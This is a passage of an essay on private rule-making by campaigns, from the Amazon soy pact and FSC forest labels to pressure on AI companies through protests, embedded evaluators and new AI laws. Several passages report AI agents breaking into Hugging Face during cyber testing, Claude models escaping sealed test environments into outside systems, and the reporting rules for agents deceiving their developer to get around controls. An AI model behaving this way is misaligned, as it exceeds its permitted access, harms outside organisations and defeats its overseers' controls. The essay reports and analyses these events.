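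Others made the same case at the court. The growers' lawyer said the moratorium "tramples our Forest Code" (Repórter Brasil, 2026). According to the Supreme Court (STF) text of Justice Flávio Dino's vote, Mato Grosso defended its tax law by arguing that the state had to prevent private limits stricter than the law, and that rural land in poorer Amazon municipalities was falling out of use.

An invented farm shows who pays. It has 500 hectares, of which the owner may clear 100. She cleared 60 before the 2008 cutoff and now wants to clear the other 40. If soy would earn her $150 a hectare and cattle only $50, the pact costs her $4,000 a year. Her neighbour, who cleared all of his 100 hectares in 2005, loses nothing. She can also still cut the trees down and sell cattle to a slaughterhouse that has made no pledge, which was Toffoli's reason for saying in August that the pact didn't protect the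 environment. (In March he had accepted that it did, and the main estimate of its effect agrees with his earlier view.)

Probably few farmers are in her position, since the pact left plenty of land where soy could expand. The growers' lawyer told the court that about 95% of clearing in the monitored region was unrelated to soy. If he was right, few people were clearing forest to grow soy they couldn't sell. But her complaint is about who made the rule, so it isn't weaker if few people share it.

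### When a boycott becomes vigilantism

In a 2012 article, the philosopher Waheed Hussain gave this objection a general form by asking whether ethical consumerism can be an impermissible kind of vigilantism. Stanford CDDRL's *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* illustrates the problem with uncomfortable examples. If shoppers may press companies to cut carbon emissions, may they also press pharmacies to stop stocking the morning-after pill, or Wal-Mart to drop books they find offensive? Anyone who approves of boycotts only for causes they like still needs to justify that position to people who like other causes.

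Hussain compares such campaigns to a rich person bribing officials to spend more on health care for the poor. The policy may be an improvement, but the way it came about is wrong. He argues that buying power depends on property laws that the state enforces on everyone, so people who use it to change society owe their fellow citizens a say. He accepts campaigns that act as a sort of informal first stage of lawmaking, and he sets six conditions for them, which Fink and Schubert quote in full in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*. The Clayoquot Sound campaign, which pressed foreign buyers of wood and paper to cancel their contracts, meets some of these conditions.

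| Hussain's condition, in brief | The Clayoquot campaign |
|---|---|
| Nobody loses a basic liberty | Met |
| The aim is a reasonable idea of the common good | Met |
| The formal democratic process has not already dealt with the issue | Not met once the province decided in 1993 where to allow logging |
| Those in charge represent the main points of view and deliberate | Not met, since loggers had no part in it |
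| It produces standards and arguments that could become law | Doubtful, because "cancel your contracts" is not a rule for managing a forest |
| It raises awareness and, if necessary, gets the issue onto the legislative agenda | Met |

He adds that shoppers who put pressure on a community across a border must respect its democratic process. Under this rule, Hassoun explains in *Consumption and Social Change*, British shoppers may refuse Philippine goods made in breach of Philippine or international labour standards, but not goods that only fall short of British ones. By the same reasoning, German publishers should have gone on buying paper from legal logging in British Columbia. European buyers could refuse soy grown on illegally cleared land in Brazil but not on legally cleared land, which is close to what the growers wanted.

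At Clayoquot, it is hard to say whose process a foreign buyer should have respected. First Nations claimed title to land in the Sound, and a court had already stopped logging on Meares Island because of that claim. A buyer who deferred to the province was therefore taking its side in a dispute over who owned the land. Deferring to the campaigners instead meant ignoring the Nuu-chah-nulth Tribal Council, which would not support any decision that excluded logging. Hussain's rule works best where everyone agrees who the legitimate lawmaker is, but campaigns often begin where people disagree about that.

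### The defence of market pressure

Barry and MacDonald (2018) reply to this charge in *Ethical Consumerism: A Defense of Market Vigilantism*. Matsuo (2023), a political theorist who sets out the debate before taking a side, reports several of their arguments.

They reject the comparison with bribery, because a bribe corrupts a public decision and a boycott does not. They also say that asking a company to do more than the law requires does not defy the law. The province had allowed logging at Clayoquot, and a publisher that cancelled an order did not change that permission. This seems right, but a legal right to produce something is worth much less if almost every big buyer refuses to take it, so the argument would not have comforted a logger who lost his job, or the soy farmer with 40 hectares she is legally allowed to clear.

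They have a stronger objection to the condition about issues the democratic process has already dealt with. Legislatures keep returning to hard problems, so they rarely finish with one. British Columbia changed its logging rules more than once after its 1993 decision on Clayoquot. If any official decision closed the matter, campaigns would be legitimate only on issues that governments had never made a decision about.

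Barry and MacDonald still expect people who press a distant company to doubt their own information, look for more, and hold back if they can't find reasonable grounds. Campaigners should also pay attention to how much more power they have than the people they affect. Under those rules, a European publisher in 1993 could have cancelled its contract, but not just because of a photograph of a stump. The publisher would first have had to find out what the people who lived around the Sound wanted.

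Fink and Schubert attack the distinction on which Hussain's whole argument rests. He exempts shoppers who buy on price and quality, because markets need such choices to make people better off. A publisher that dropped Canadian pulp because Finnish pulp was cheaper would not have to meet any of his six conditions, while one that dropped it to save a forest would have to meet them all. The logging company loses the same order either way. The second publisher could also escape its obligations just by ceasing to care about the forest. Hussain accepts that ordinary shopping reshapes whole towns, so it is hard to see why only shoppers with ethical motives should have to consult anybody.

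Hussain later turned from shoppers to companies. In *Accountable to Whom?*, Hussain and Moriarty (2018) argue that businesses should have no part in making policy, even in private schemes. Competition constantly pushes businesses to argue for whatever is profitable, so they can't be trusted to argue for the common good. In the paper's view, campaign groups and other organisations that genuinely represent political views should decide the rules, and businesses should carry them out and answer to others for how they do it.

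In British Columbia, this would have barred MacMillan Bloedel from writing its own promise to phase out clear-cutting. It would also have denied the logging companies a vote in the talks over the Great Bear Rainforest, though campaigners could still have bargained with them about carrying out the result. Greenpeace would probably qualify for a seat, since people join it for its politics. It's less clear whether the loggers' union would. Its members joined because of their jobs, and Hussain and Moriarty give much the same reason for saying that a company doesn't represent its workers' political views. Seating Greenpeace but not the union would have strengthened the complaint that nobody elected the campaigners.

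### What a private rule-maker can offer instead of votes

Private schemes can't claim legitimacy from an election, so they and their defenders appeal to consent, balanced representation, open procedure, expertise and results. FSC has a better claim to legitimacy than most.

In Benjamin Cashore's 2002 account, a label has authority because companies choose to accept it. A landowner who can turn to a rival label has a real choice, and many have switched. A sawmill whose biggest customer demands the certificate has less choice, and people who live beside the forest and never sold anything have none. In 2007, Steven Bernstein and Cashore set a harder test, under which a scheme becomes politically legitimate only when the people involved accept it as the proper place to make decisions, rather than working out each time whether staying is in their interest. The soy traders left within days of losing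 a tax break, so they had clearly not accepted their scheme in this way.

FSC gives equal votes to environmental, social and economic members, split between North and South, which is an unusually serious attempt at balance. Hussain and Moriarty, however, would give companies no votes. They also cite earlier critics, Edward and Willmott, who thought FSC listened too much to certifiers and commercial clients and too little to local communities and indigenous people. Albertsen (2022), in *Democratic Ethical Consumption and Social Justice*, writes that the logging companies in the scheme seem to represent only themselves.

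If landowners had no vote, more of them would probably leave FSC for existing industry labels, so FSC would represent people better but govern less forest. Hassoun would accept a less inclusive scheme if it protected forests better, but her example of such a scheme is the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, the American timber industry's own label.

The people most obviously missing are those who can't afford to take part. A villager who gathers food in a logging concession may have a strong interest in the rules but no organisation to join. A seat in the southern half of the social chamber helps him only if somebody there speaks for people like him. Klaus Dingwerth, a political scientist who studied FSC, treated inclusion as one part of democratic legitimacy, alongside control over decision-makers and the quality of the argument, and a scheme can do well on one of these and badly on another.

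The legal scholar Errol Meidinger noticed that forest labelling schemes had borrowed procedures from government agencies, such as publishing drafts and inviting comments. These procedures make it harder to write arbitrary rules, but they also favour people with time, money and legal help.

Expertise justifies less than it may seem to. A forester can work out how wide a strip of trees will keep soil out of a stream. But knowing about soil gives the forester no special standing to say whether a village should give up income to protect the stream.

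The remaining justification is results, on which Hassoun relies most heavily. She thinks people may generally press for change outside the democratic process, within moral limits, if the change is actually for the better. Sincerely believing that it is better is not enough. This test is hard to use when campaigners need it. Nobody campaigning in 1993 could have known whether the FSC label would help, and the studies of it took decades to appear and still have conflicting findings. Albertsen makes a similar point and thinks uncertainty is a reason to prefer democratic decisions, since deliberation tends to improve them.

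The soy pact did worse than FSC on most of these counts. It had good results and good satellite maps, but growers had no chamber of their own that could block a rule.

### Democracy in the marketplace

Campaigners reply more bluntly that elected government is often democratic in name only. In *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism*, Baron quotes RAN's Michael Brune as saying, "We felt we could create more democracy in the marketplace than in the government."

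In some places Brune had a good case. When officials in Sabah kept a forest inventory secret for their ministers' benefit, they weren't carrying out voters' wishes. Barry and MacDonald argue that lobbying, donations and advertising give companies so much influence over policy debates that a boycott can make political influence more equal. Hassoun adds that old-growth forest could be lost before politicians return to the issue. After years of debate over logging on American public land, the Bush administration changed the rules of the Northwest Forest Plan and made old growth easier to cut.

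The reply is much weaker for Brazil. The federal government was already acting against illegal clearing before the soy moratorium began, and the pact added a ban on buying soy grown on legally cleared land. A legislature isn't captured just because it passed a law that campaigners think too lax, even though the farm lobby surely helped to shape it. To claim capture, campaigners need evidence like the secret inventory.

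Buying power is also unequal, which Brune's phrase leaves out. A household that spends $50,000 a year has ten times the buying power of one that spends $5,000, and a family living off its own plot has hardly any. Hussain warns that if consumers may use this power as they like, those in rich countries will be in control. One of his examples is American Jews' tourist boycott of Mexico after it voted in 1975 for a United Nations resolution that called Zionism a form of racism. Whatever one thinks of the resolution, Palestinians had no comparable spending to withdraw.

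Shoppers rarely decide anything in a corporate campaign. RAN's staff chose Home Depot, wrote the demand and judged when to stop. Its donors could stop giving and its members could leave, but Chilean loggers and Indonesian mill workers could do neither. *Is Consumer Activism Economic Democracy?* argues that "organized buying", a targeted effort to reach one goal, has fundamentally different democratic potential from ethical consumption. A logger can at least complain to the people running a targeted campaign.

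Elections also leave out some of the people a law affects. Hussain and Moriarty discuss the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's principle that everyone a rule may affect should take part in making it. Clearing forest in the Amazon adds to warming everywhere, but a farmer in Bangladesh has no vote in Brasília and so had no say over the Forest Code. The Brazilian grower, who had no say over the pact, still has a complaint, but leaving the matter to Brazil's Congress would not have given everyone affected a voice either.

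So the charge is serious against the soy pact's treatment of legal clearing, but much weaker against a campaign over illegal logging in a country whose officials are selling the forest. Campaigners can address it in both cases.

### Making a private rule fairer

Matsuo defends what he calls "restrained vigilantism", under which campaigners need not aim at legislation but must accept limits on how they use market power. A civilresistance.info summary of the philosopher Valentin Beck's work lists two similar limits, proportionality and transparency. Proportionality means keeping the damage in line with the wrong and sparing people who had no part in it.

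Campaigners can include the people affected in the negotiations. For soy, this would have meant including small growers as well as their national association, which may not represent them. A veto would have let them block the pact, so it would have been better to offer them a vote, a published dissent if they lost, and compensation. Paying the farmer in the example $4,000 a year would cover her loss. Traders and European retailers could share the cost, since they wanted a rule stricter than Brazil's.

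Anyone should be able to read the demand, the evidence behind it, the final agreement and the names of those who negotiated it. Campaigners should also say whom they represent, even when it is their donors.

**Farmers should be able to appeal.** Satellite data sometimes give the wrong date for when a field was cleared, and the farmer needs an answer before the harvest spoils. The person who decides the appeal should not depend on the trader or the campaign group for work. An appeal should also cover whether the rule is fair in an unusual case, which the fisheries label's objection process does not.

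**Agreements like the soy pact should have an expiry date.** If the pact's members had kept renewing it for short periods, they would have had to defend the rule to growers every few years. Only the agreement should expire, not the cutoff date for clearing.

**Deference to a later law.** Albertsen suggests giving priority to democratic decisions when they would work at least as well as private pressure, or when nobody knows which would work better. A campaign can apply this by stating at the start which law would satisfy it. It need not accept every law on the subject, since a law that lets farmers clear land does not require companies to buy what is grown there. Tribuna do Paraná's *STF valida moratória da soja e mantém restrições estaduais* reports that Dino described his vote as an "idea of balance". His vote also left companies free to choose what they buy. Greenpeace Brazil's lawyer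 had told the court that the state tax laws punish voluntary environmental efforts, Datagro reports, and a campaign has no duty to welcome a law that does so.

In 1993, the Clayoquot campaigners could have told European buyers to resume their orders once the province and the First Nations agreed on where to log, even if the agreement allowed more logging than the campaigners wanted.

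## Pressing AI companies directly

Five companies train most of the leading AI models outside China: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). RAN planned on running at most three corporate campaigns at a time, which would be enough to press more than half of these companies at once. Newspapers cover the companies daily, and several of their leaders have said publicly that what they are building could be catastrophic, which gives campaigners advantages they wouldn't have against a pulp mill. But AI developers do much worse on the rest of the checklist for choosing a target.

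### Who could hurt an AI company

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the easiest to measure because it had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue between January and September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). That averages 5% each, so Anthropic could lose 5% of its sales if one large customer left, a loss that would severely hurt the invented furniture chain.

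The damage might not show for long, though. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. At that pace, Anthropic would make up a 5% loss of revenue in less than two weeks. If it was short of computing power, it could also sell somebody else the capacity that the departed customer had been using.

Individual subscribers matter more to OpenAI, whose ChatGPT has a mass audience. They can switch to another chatbot in minutes, so a boycott is easy to join. But their money then goes to a competitor, which helps little if the campaign objects to the AI race itself.

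Staff have more power, and they have used it. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of employees signed a letter of protest. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and he was back within days. The OpenAI case is not very comforting for campaigners, because the staff were defending a man the board had said it no longer trusted, and many were about to sell shares in the company.

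Outside shareholders have little say at Anthropic. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders will keep control through a special class of share, and together with the employees they can overrule the trust meant to guard the company's mission. A shareholder revolt like the one at Home Depot would embarrass the founders without forcing them to do anything. The company also has about $131 billion on hand, so it doesn't need to please a lender soon.

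### What it costs to give way

Some demands are very easy for an AI company to meet. For example, a company that has already tested a model only has to write up the results to publish a safety report.

A pause in training could cost Anthropic much more than losing some of its customers. Suppose a three-month pause held its quarterly revenue at $16.8 billion, when it would otherwise have grown by another 45%. Anthropic would lose about $7.6 billion in sales, nine times what it would lose in a quarter if 5% of its business left. The comparison is crude, since Anthropic could still sell its existing models to new customers. But it also leaves out what the company probably fears most, that a rival would use those three months to get ahead. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic plans to use AI to build better AI, and expects to lose to its competitors if it fails.

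Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power, or about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Those payments would be hard to keep up during a long halt in the work that is supposed to fund them.

A conditional pause is a promise to stop if all rivals stop, so a company that makes one gives up nothing until they agree. Campaigners should find such a promise fairly easy to win, but for the same reason it may never change what anyone does.

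Outsiders would also struggle to verify a pause. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report, and a satellite can photograph a cleared field in Mato Grosso. But a photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and the companies use powerful models internally that they haven't released.

Campaigners have little leverage over some developers. These include companies, many of them Chinese, that publish *open-weight* models, which anybody can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that the best of these models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag on cyber skills was six to seven months, according to an October analysis on Epoch AI's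 *Open-weight models* page, and the leading open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

So if every company that a San Francisco march could influence had stopped in early December 2026, and the others had kept up their pace, then by about April 2027 anyone could have downloaded a model as capable as the best closed ones. The other companies might slow down with nobody to copy, and test scores may make their models look closer to the best than they are. Still, a boycott in California puts little pressure on a company in Beijing, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

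### The campaigns of 2025

PauseAI, a protest group that wants a halt to the most advanced training, started with a demand that was easy to meet, which was that Google keep its existing promises. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google had promised to test its models rigorously and be open about whether outsiders, including governments, took part. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed this out on 9 April, and a week later Google published a report that did not mention any outside testing. On 28 April it added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. This account comes from PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, which accuses Google of breaking one commitment in spirit and another, on disclosing government involvement, outright.

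PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) describes what the group called its biggest protest yet, held in June outside the London office of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Google had published the safety report two months earlier, so the protest didn't cause its release. The journalists may have helped prompt the release, unless Google was about to publish anyway.

PauseAI's members then emailed their MPs. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed PauseAI UK's (2025) letter accusing Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) gave the letter national coverage. Google told TIME that it had given Britain's AI Security Institute access to the model only after releasing it. This answered one of the campaign's questions, but Google made no new commitment.

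The Midas Project, a small American watchdog, tracks AI companies' promises. In May 2025 it pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline for a finished safety framework. xAI published one in August, but by then it had also signed the safety chapter of a European Union code of practice that calls for such a framework, so the watchdog deserves at most part of the credit. OpenAI, another of its targets, later subpoenaed the group, and legal bills hurt a small group much more than they hurt OpenAI. Baron and Diermeier's model predicts this sort of behaviour from a company that wants to look tough.

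Two men went on hunger strike that September. Guido Reichstadter held his strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and wanted the company to stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, sat outside DeepMind and asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if its competitors also stopped. Neither man got what he asked for. Trazzi ended his strike after about a week for health reasons, and Reichstadter ended his after about a month.

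In January 2026, however, a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause and he replied, "I think so", according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race': Workers, students protest at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's US offices* (2026). The strike may have helped prompt the question, but a passing remark in an interview is much weaker than a commitment.

### Boycotts and marches in 2026

The largest consumer boycott of the year was more about politics and war than runaway AI. The QuitGPT campaign asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions because OpenAI's president had given millions of dollars to a political committee supporting Donald Trump. The campaign grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Within days, OpenAI added wording to the agreement restricting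 domestic surveillance.

OpenAI conceded quickly by the standards of corporate campaigns, though the press and some of its employees were objecting too. It gave up little, since it kept the contract. Many of the people who cancelled moved to Claude.

Trazzi meanwhile organized a series of marches called Stop the AI Race to press his demand. Nearly 200 people joined in March and about 400 in July. They asked the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing if all the others credibly did the same. Financial Express reported that the companies had not replied directly by July.

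After that, the demands multiplied. In September, dozens of marchers called for a pause, a global treaty and a local state of emergency, and urged staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to resign (Africanews, *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*, 2026). In October, protesters nationwide called for a freeze by the companies and rules from Congress (KQED, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*, 2026). On 19 November, about a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's offices on the day the company went public (AFP, *'We don’t want to die': protesters slam Claude creator Anthropic after IPO*, 2026).

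These numbers are small compared with the 12,000 people at Clayoquot Sound or RAN's 600 demonstrations against Home Depot. The longer list of demands probably didn't help either. A chief executive can agree to a conditional pause but can't deliver a treaty, so a company facing five demands has an easy excuse for answering none of them.

### What changed the companies' minds

In September 2026 the companies suddenly offered a lot. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", whose title echoed a July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and called on the industry to coordinate its pace. Altman pledged that OpenAI would host evaluators too. Amodei's call for coordination was close to what Trazzi had demanded in his hunger strike a year earlier.

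The events of July are the better explanation. On the day of the 400-person march, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) began breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cyber skills. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had escaped from sealed test environments and got into outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of the industry, and the companies signed an accord at the White House. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says political pressure forced OpenAI to act, and notes that California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its evaluators.

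Anthropic also told investors that it had delayed training a powerful new model, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). This was a kind of pause, but Anthropic cited security concerns, not protests, as the reason.

Campaigners may still have influenced what the companies turned to once they were frightened. A conditional pause was a familiar idea by September partly because protesters had been chanting it outside the companies' offices since March. Nobody can measure that influence, and the companies haven't committed to much yet. In the prospectus, Anthropic agreed unilaterally to host evaluators, but by Mowshowitz's account it will slow down only if the whole industry does.

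### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had promised to pause without that condition. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy said the company would stop training more capable models if it didn't have adequate safeguards for them. The promise seems to have had some effect while it lasted. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for biological weapons, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold in the policy.

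Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while others raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that if only careful developers stopped, careless ones would set the pace.

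The argument is reasonable, but it was just as true in 2023. Since then, keeping a promise to pause had become more expensive. Doing so costs nothing while the dangerous models are years away but billions of dollars when they are close, and no outsider could make Anthropic lose nearly that much for breaking the promise. Ford's fuel-economy pledge ended in much the same way, when buyers wanted large cars.

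Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, raised a different worry. He thought that if there were no firm thresholds, the danger could build up slowly without ever setting off an alarm.

The new policy replaces the pause with published risk reports, some of which outsiders review. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on models automating AI research, and published both its original review and an updated one, with a list of the differences. Readers can now check Anthropic's reasoning better than before, but the company would not have to stop anything if a review were damning.

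### What the evaluators can see

The September pledge was to give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Six days later, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. But Accenture already ran a joint business with Anthropic, and Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. FSC's auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, but they aren't usually in the timber business themselves.

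METR's arrival in October was more convincing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish its results, and that the company is also working with SecureBio and talking to Hugging Face. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The terms of these arrangements vary a good deal.

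| Evaluator | Access | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | No prior approval, but limited redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI may ask for redactions; staff conversations are usable only if OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can establish the finding independently |
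| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI may ask for redactions |

The details of METR's arrangement come from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, while those of the other arrangements come from the evaluators themselves. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI vets the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. But Transluce is taking no payment, can report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give an uncensored version of its report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work.

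In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI has plausibly met its obligations under the White House accord but not Altman's stronger promise of 12 September. That looks correct based on the published terms. However, OpenAI calls the current arrangement a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, so OpenAI could still fulfill the promise late.

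Deep access has already produced useful findings at Anthropic. METR estimated that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing AI research probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders who saw only released models could have missed this. But Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow progress down, and that METR said the public version lacked some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. METR had been working on the investigation for months, so the September pledge may have contributed little to it.

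AI companies face no penalty for a bad finding. An FSC auditor can withdraw a certificate, but an AI evaluator can only publish criticism and hope someone acts on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies ignore the results when deciding what to build.

### Who could play the retailer's part

The closest match to Home Depot in size is a cloud provider. Amazon and Google resell Claude to their own customers, and 48% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September came through cloud providers, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). These providers could refuse to sell any model that lacked an independent assessment.

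Amazon and Google have strong reasons not to threaten to drop Claude over safety. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, so Amazon would be threatening one of its best customers. Google sells competing models, so dropping Claude on safety grounds would look like an attack on a rival. Both might also worry that competition authorities would act against them, as Brazil's did against the soy traders.

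Large business customers are more promising. More than half of the Fortune 500 each spend at least $100,000 a year on Claude, and about 250 customers spend at least $10 million. Many have brands that campaigners could threaten. But they may not be able to leave. The software company Zapier polled 500 American executives, and 47% said their business would stop working properly if their main AI supplier shut off service the next day.

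But that can change. In the summer of 2026 the authorities ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models, and it could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone. One technology executive told ITPro that teams which had prepared for losing a supplier "barely noticed". A bank that can change AI suppliers overnight to protect itself can also threaten to change them over safety. Campaigners could ask such customers to put a clause in their next contract that makes renewal depend on a published outside assessment, including a list of what the evaluator wasn't allowed to see. Evaluators' findings now carry no penalty. This clause would add one, and asking for it would take the customer very little effort.

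Insurers might apply some of the same pressure by charging businesses more for cover if they use unassessed models, which would give a vague risk a definite cost. But in late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, which suggests that they would rather avoid the risk than supervise it. An insurer also has little influence over a developer with $131 billion in hand, and no insurer could pay for the kind of catastrophe the hunger strikers feared.

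### Lessons from older labels

A contract clause needs a standard to refer to. In *Governing AI through ethical standards*, Auld, Casovan and colleagues (2022) used older private schemes, including sustainability schemes, to predict what such standards would do. The Responsible AI Institute, where two of the four researchers worked, summarises three ways in which companies and campaigns use private rules: to fend off governments, to push governments towards particular rules, or to set an example that governments choose to follow. German industry tried to fend off a law with its 1995 climate declaration, while the soy traders' satellite checks became an example for a law, whether or not the traders intended that.

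In 2022 the researchers thought that most work on AI ethics standards was pushing, in which rival groups promote their own rules and hope governments will adopt them. They expected early standards to have an advantage, because later rules tend to build on existing ones. They also expected sudden events to upset the arrangements, and the attack on Hugging Face was one such event.

Mueller and Yoo (2026) are more favorable to private rules. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, they argue that voluntary standards written through an open process are the most promising "second-best" way to govern AI when practical constraints rule out the ideal one, and they point to the success of standards in earlier digital technology. That comparison is a little too optimistic for AI safety. Companies follow internet standards out of self-interest, because otherwise they can't connect to anybody, but a company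 that ignores a safety standard may get its next model out sooner. Companies could also gain by ignoring forest labels, which is why the labels needed support from a large buyer such as Home Depot.

The AI Evaluator Forum has already published a standard for evaluators, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions. Transluce will use it to describe its conditions at OpenAI. If Auld and colleagues are right about early movers, campaigners should press now for stricter terms, for example on access to unreleased models, before customers and governments start copying the standard.

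## Pressing for AI law

An evaluator who finds a fault at Anthropic or OpenAI can publish it but can't punish anyone. Governments can impose penalties, and by December 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws aimed at the companies that train the most capable models.

### What the laws require

| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
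| EU AI Act | Document models, assess and reduce the risks of the most advanced ones | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days | $1m per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
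| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus an independent audit every year | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations | Registration from January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

The EU law covers every provider of a general-purpose model on the European market. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission and deal with what the law calls systemic risks. According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed a code of practice that sets out how to do this. For the first year the Commission could only talk to companies about their compliance. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these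 powers as a sequence that starts with requests for information. Even at that stage, a company can be fined for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer.

The state laws put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's law (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025) requires these companies to publish a framework for managing *catastrophic risk*, the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Whenever they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

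SB 53 requires a model's safety report to appear no later than the model. PauseAI had demanded almost exactly this from Google in 2025, after Gemini 2.5 Pro came out weeks before its safety report, a delay that would probably break the law today.

SB 53 also makes a company liable for breaking its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But the company still writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which SB 53 did not require it to keep.

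The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. It might not have covered the most alarming AI incident of the year, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion, OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself to get around its controls. The deception would also have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

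### How campaigners got a law in California

SB 53 was the second attempt. The first, SB 1047, would have required companies to test models before release and made them answerable for the harm they caused, according to The Hill. It passed the legislature in 2024, but several prominent California Democrats in Congress objected and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

According to a California Legislature analysis, the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the replacement bill, SB 53. It required companies to disclose much more but let them decide which tests to run and when a model was safe enough to release. It also protected employees who reported dangers. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

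Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). It had published a safety framework since 2023, so the law mostly required it to continue, while less careful competitors would have to start. Nestlé and Ferrero had a similar reason to defend Europe's deforestation law, because they had already paid to trace their ingredients. OpenAI reacted more cautiously, calling the signed law a path towards "harmonization with the federal government", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reports.

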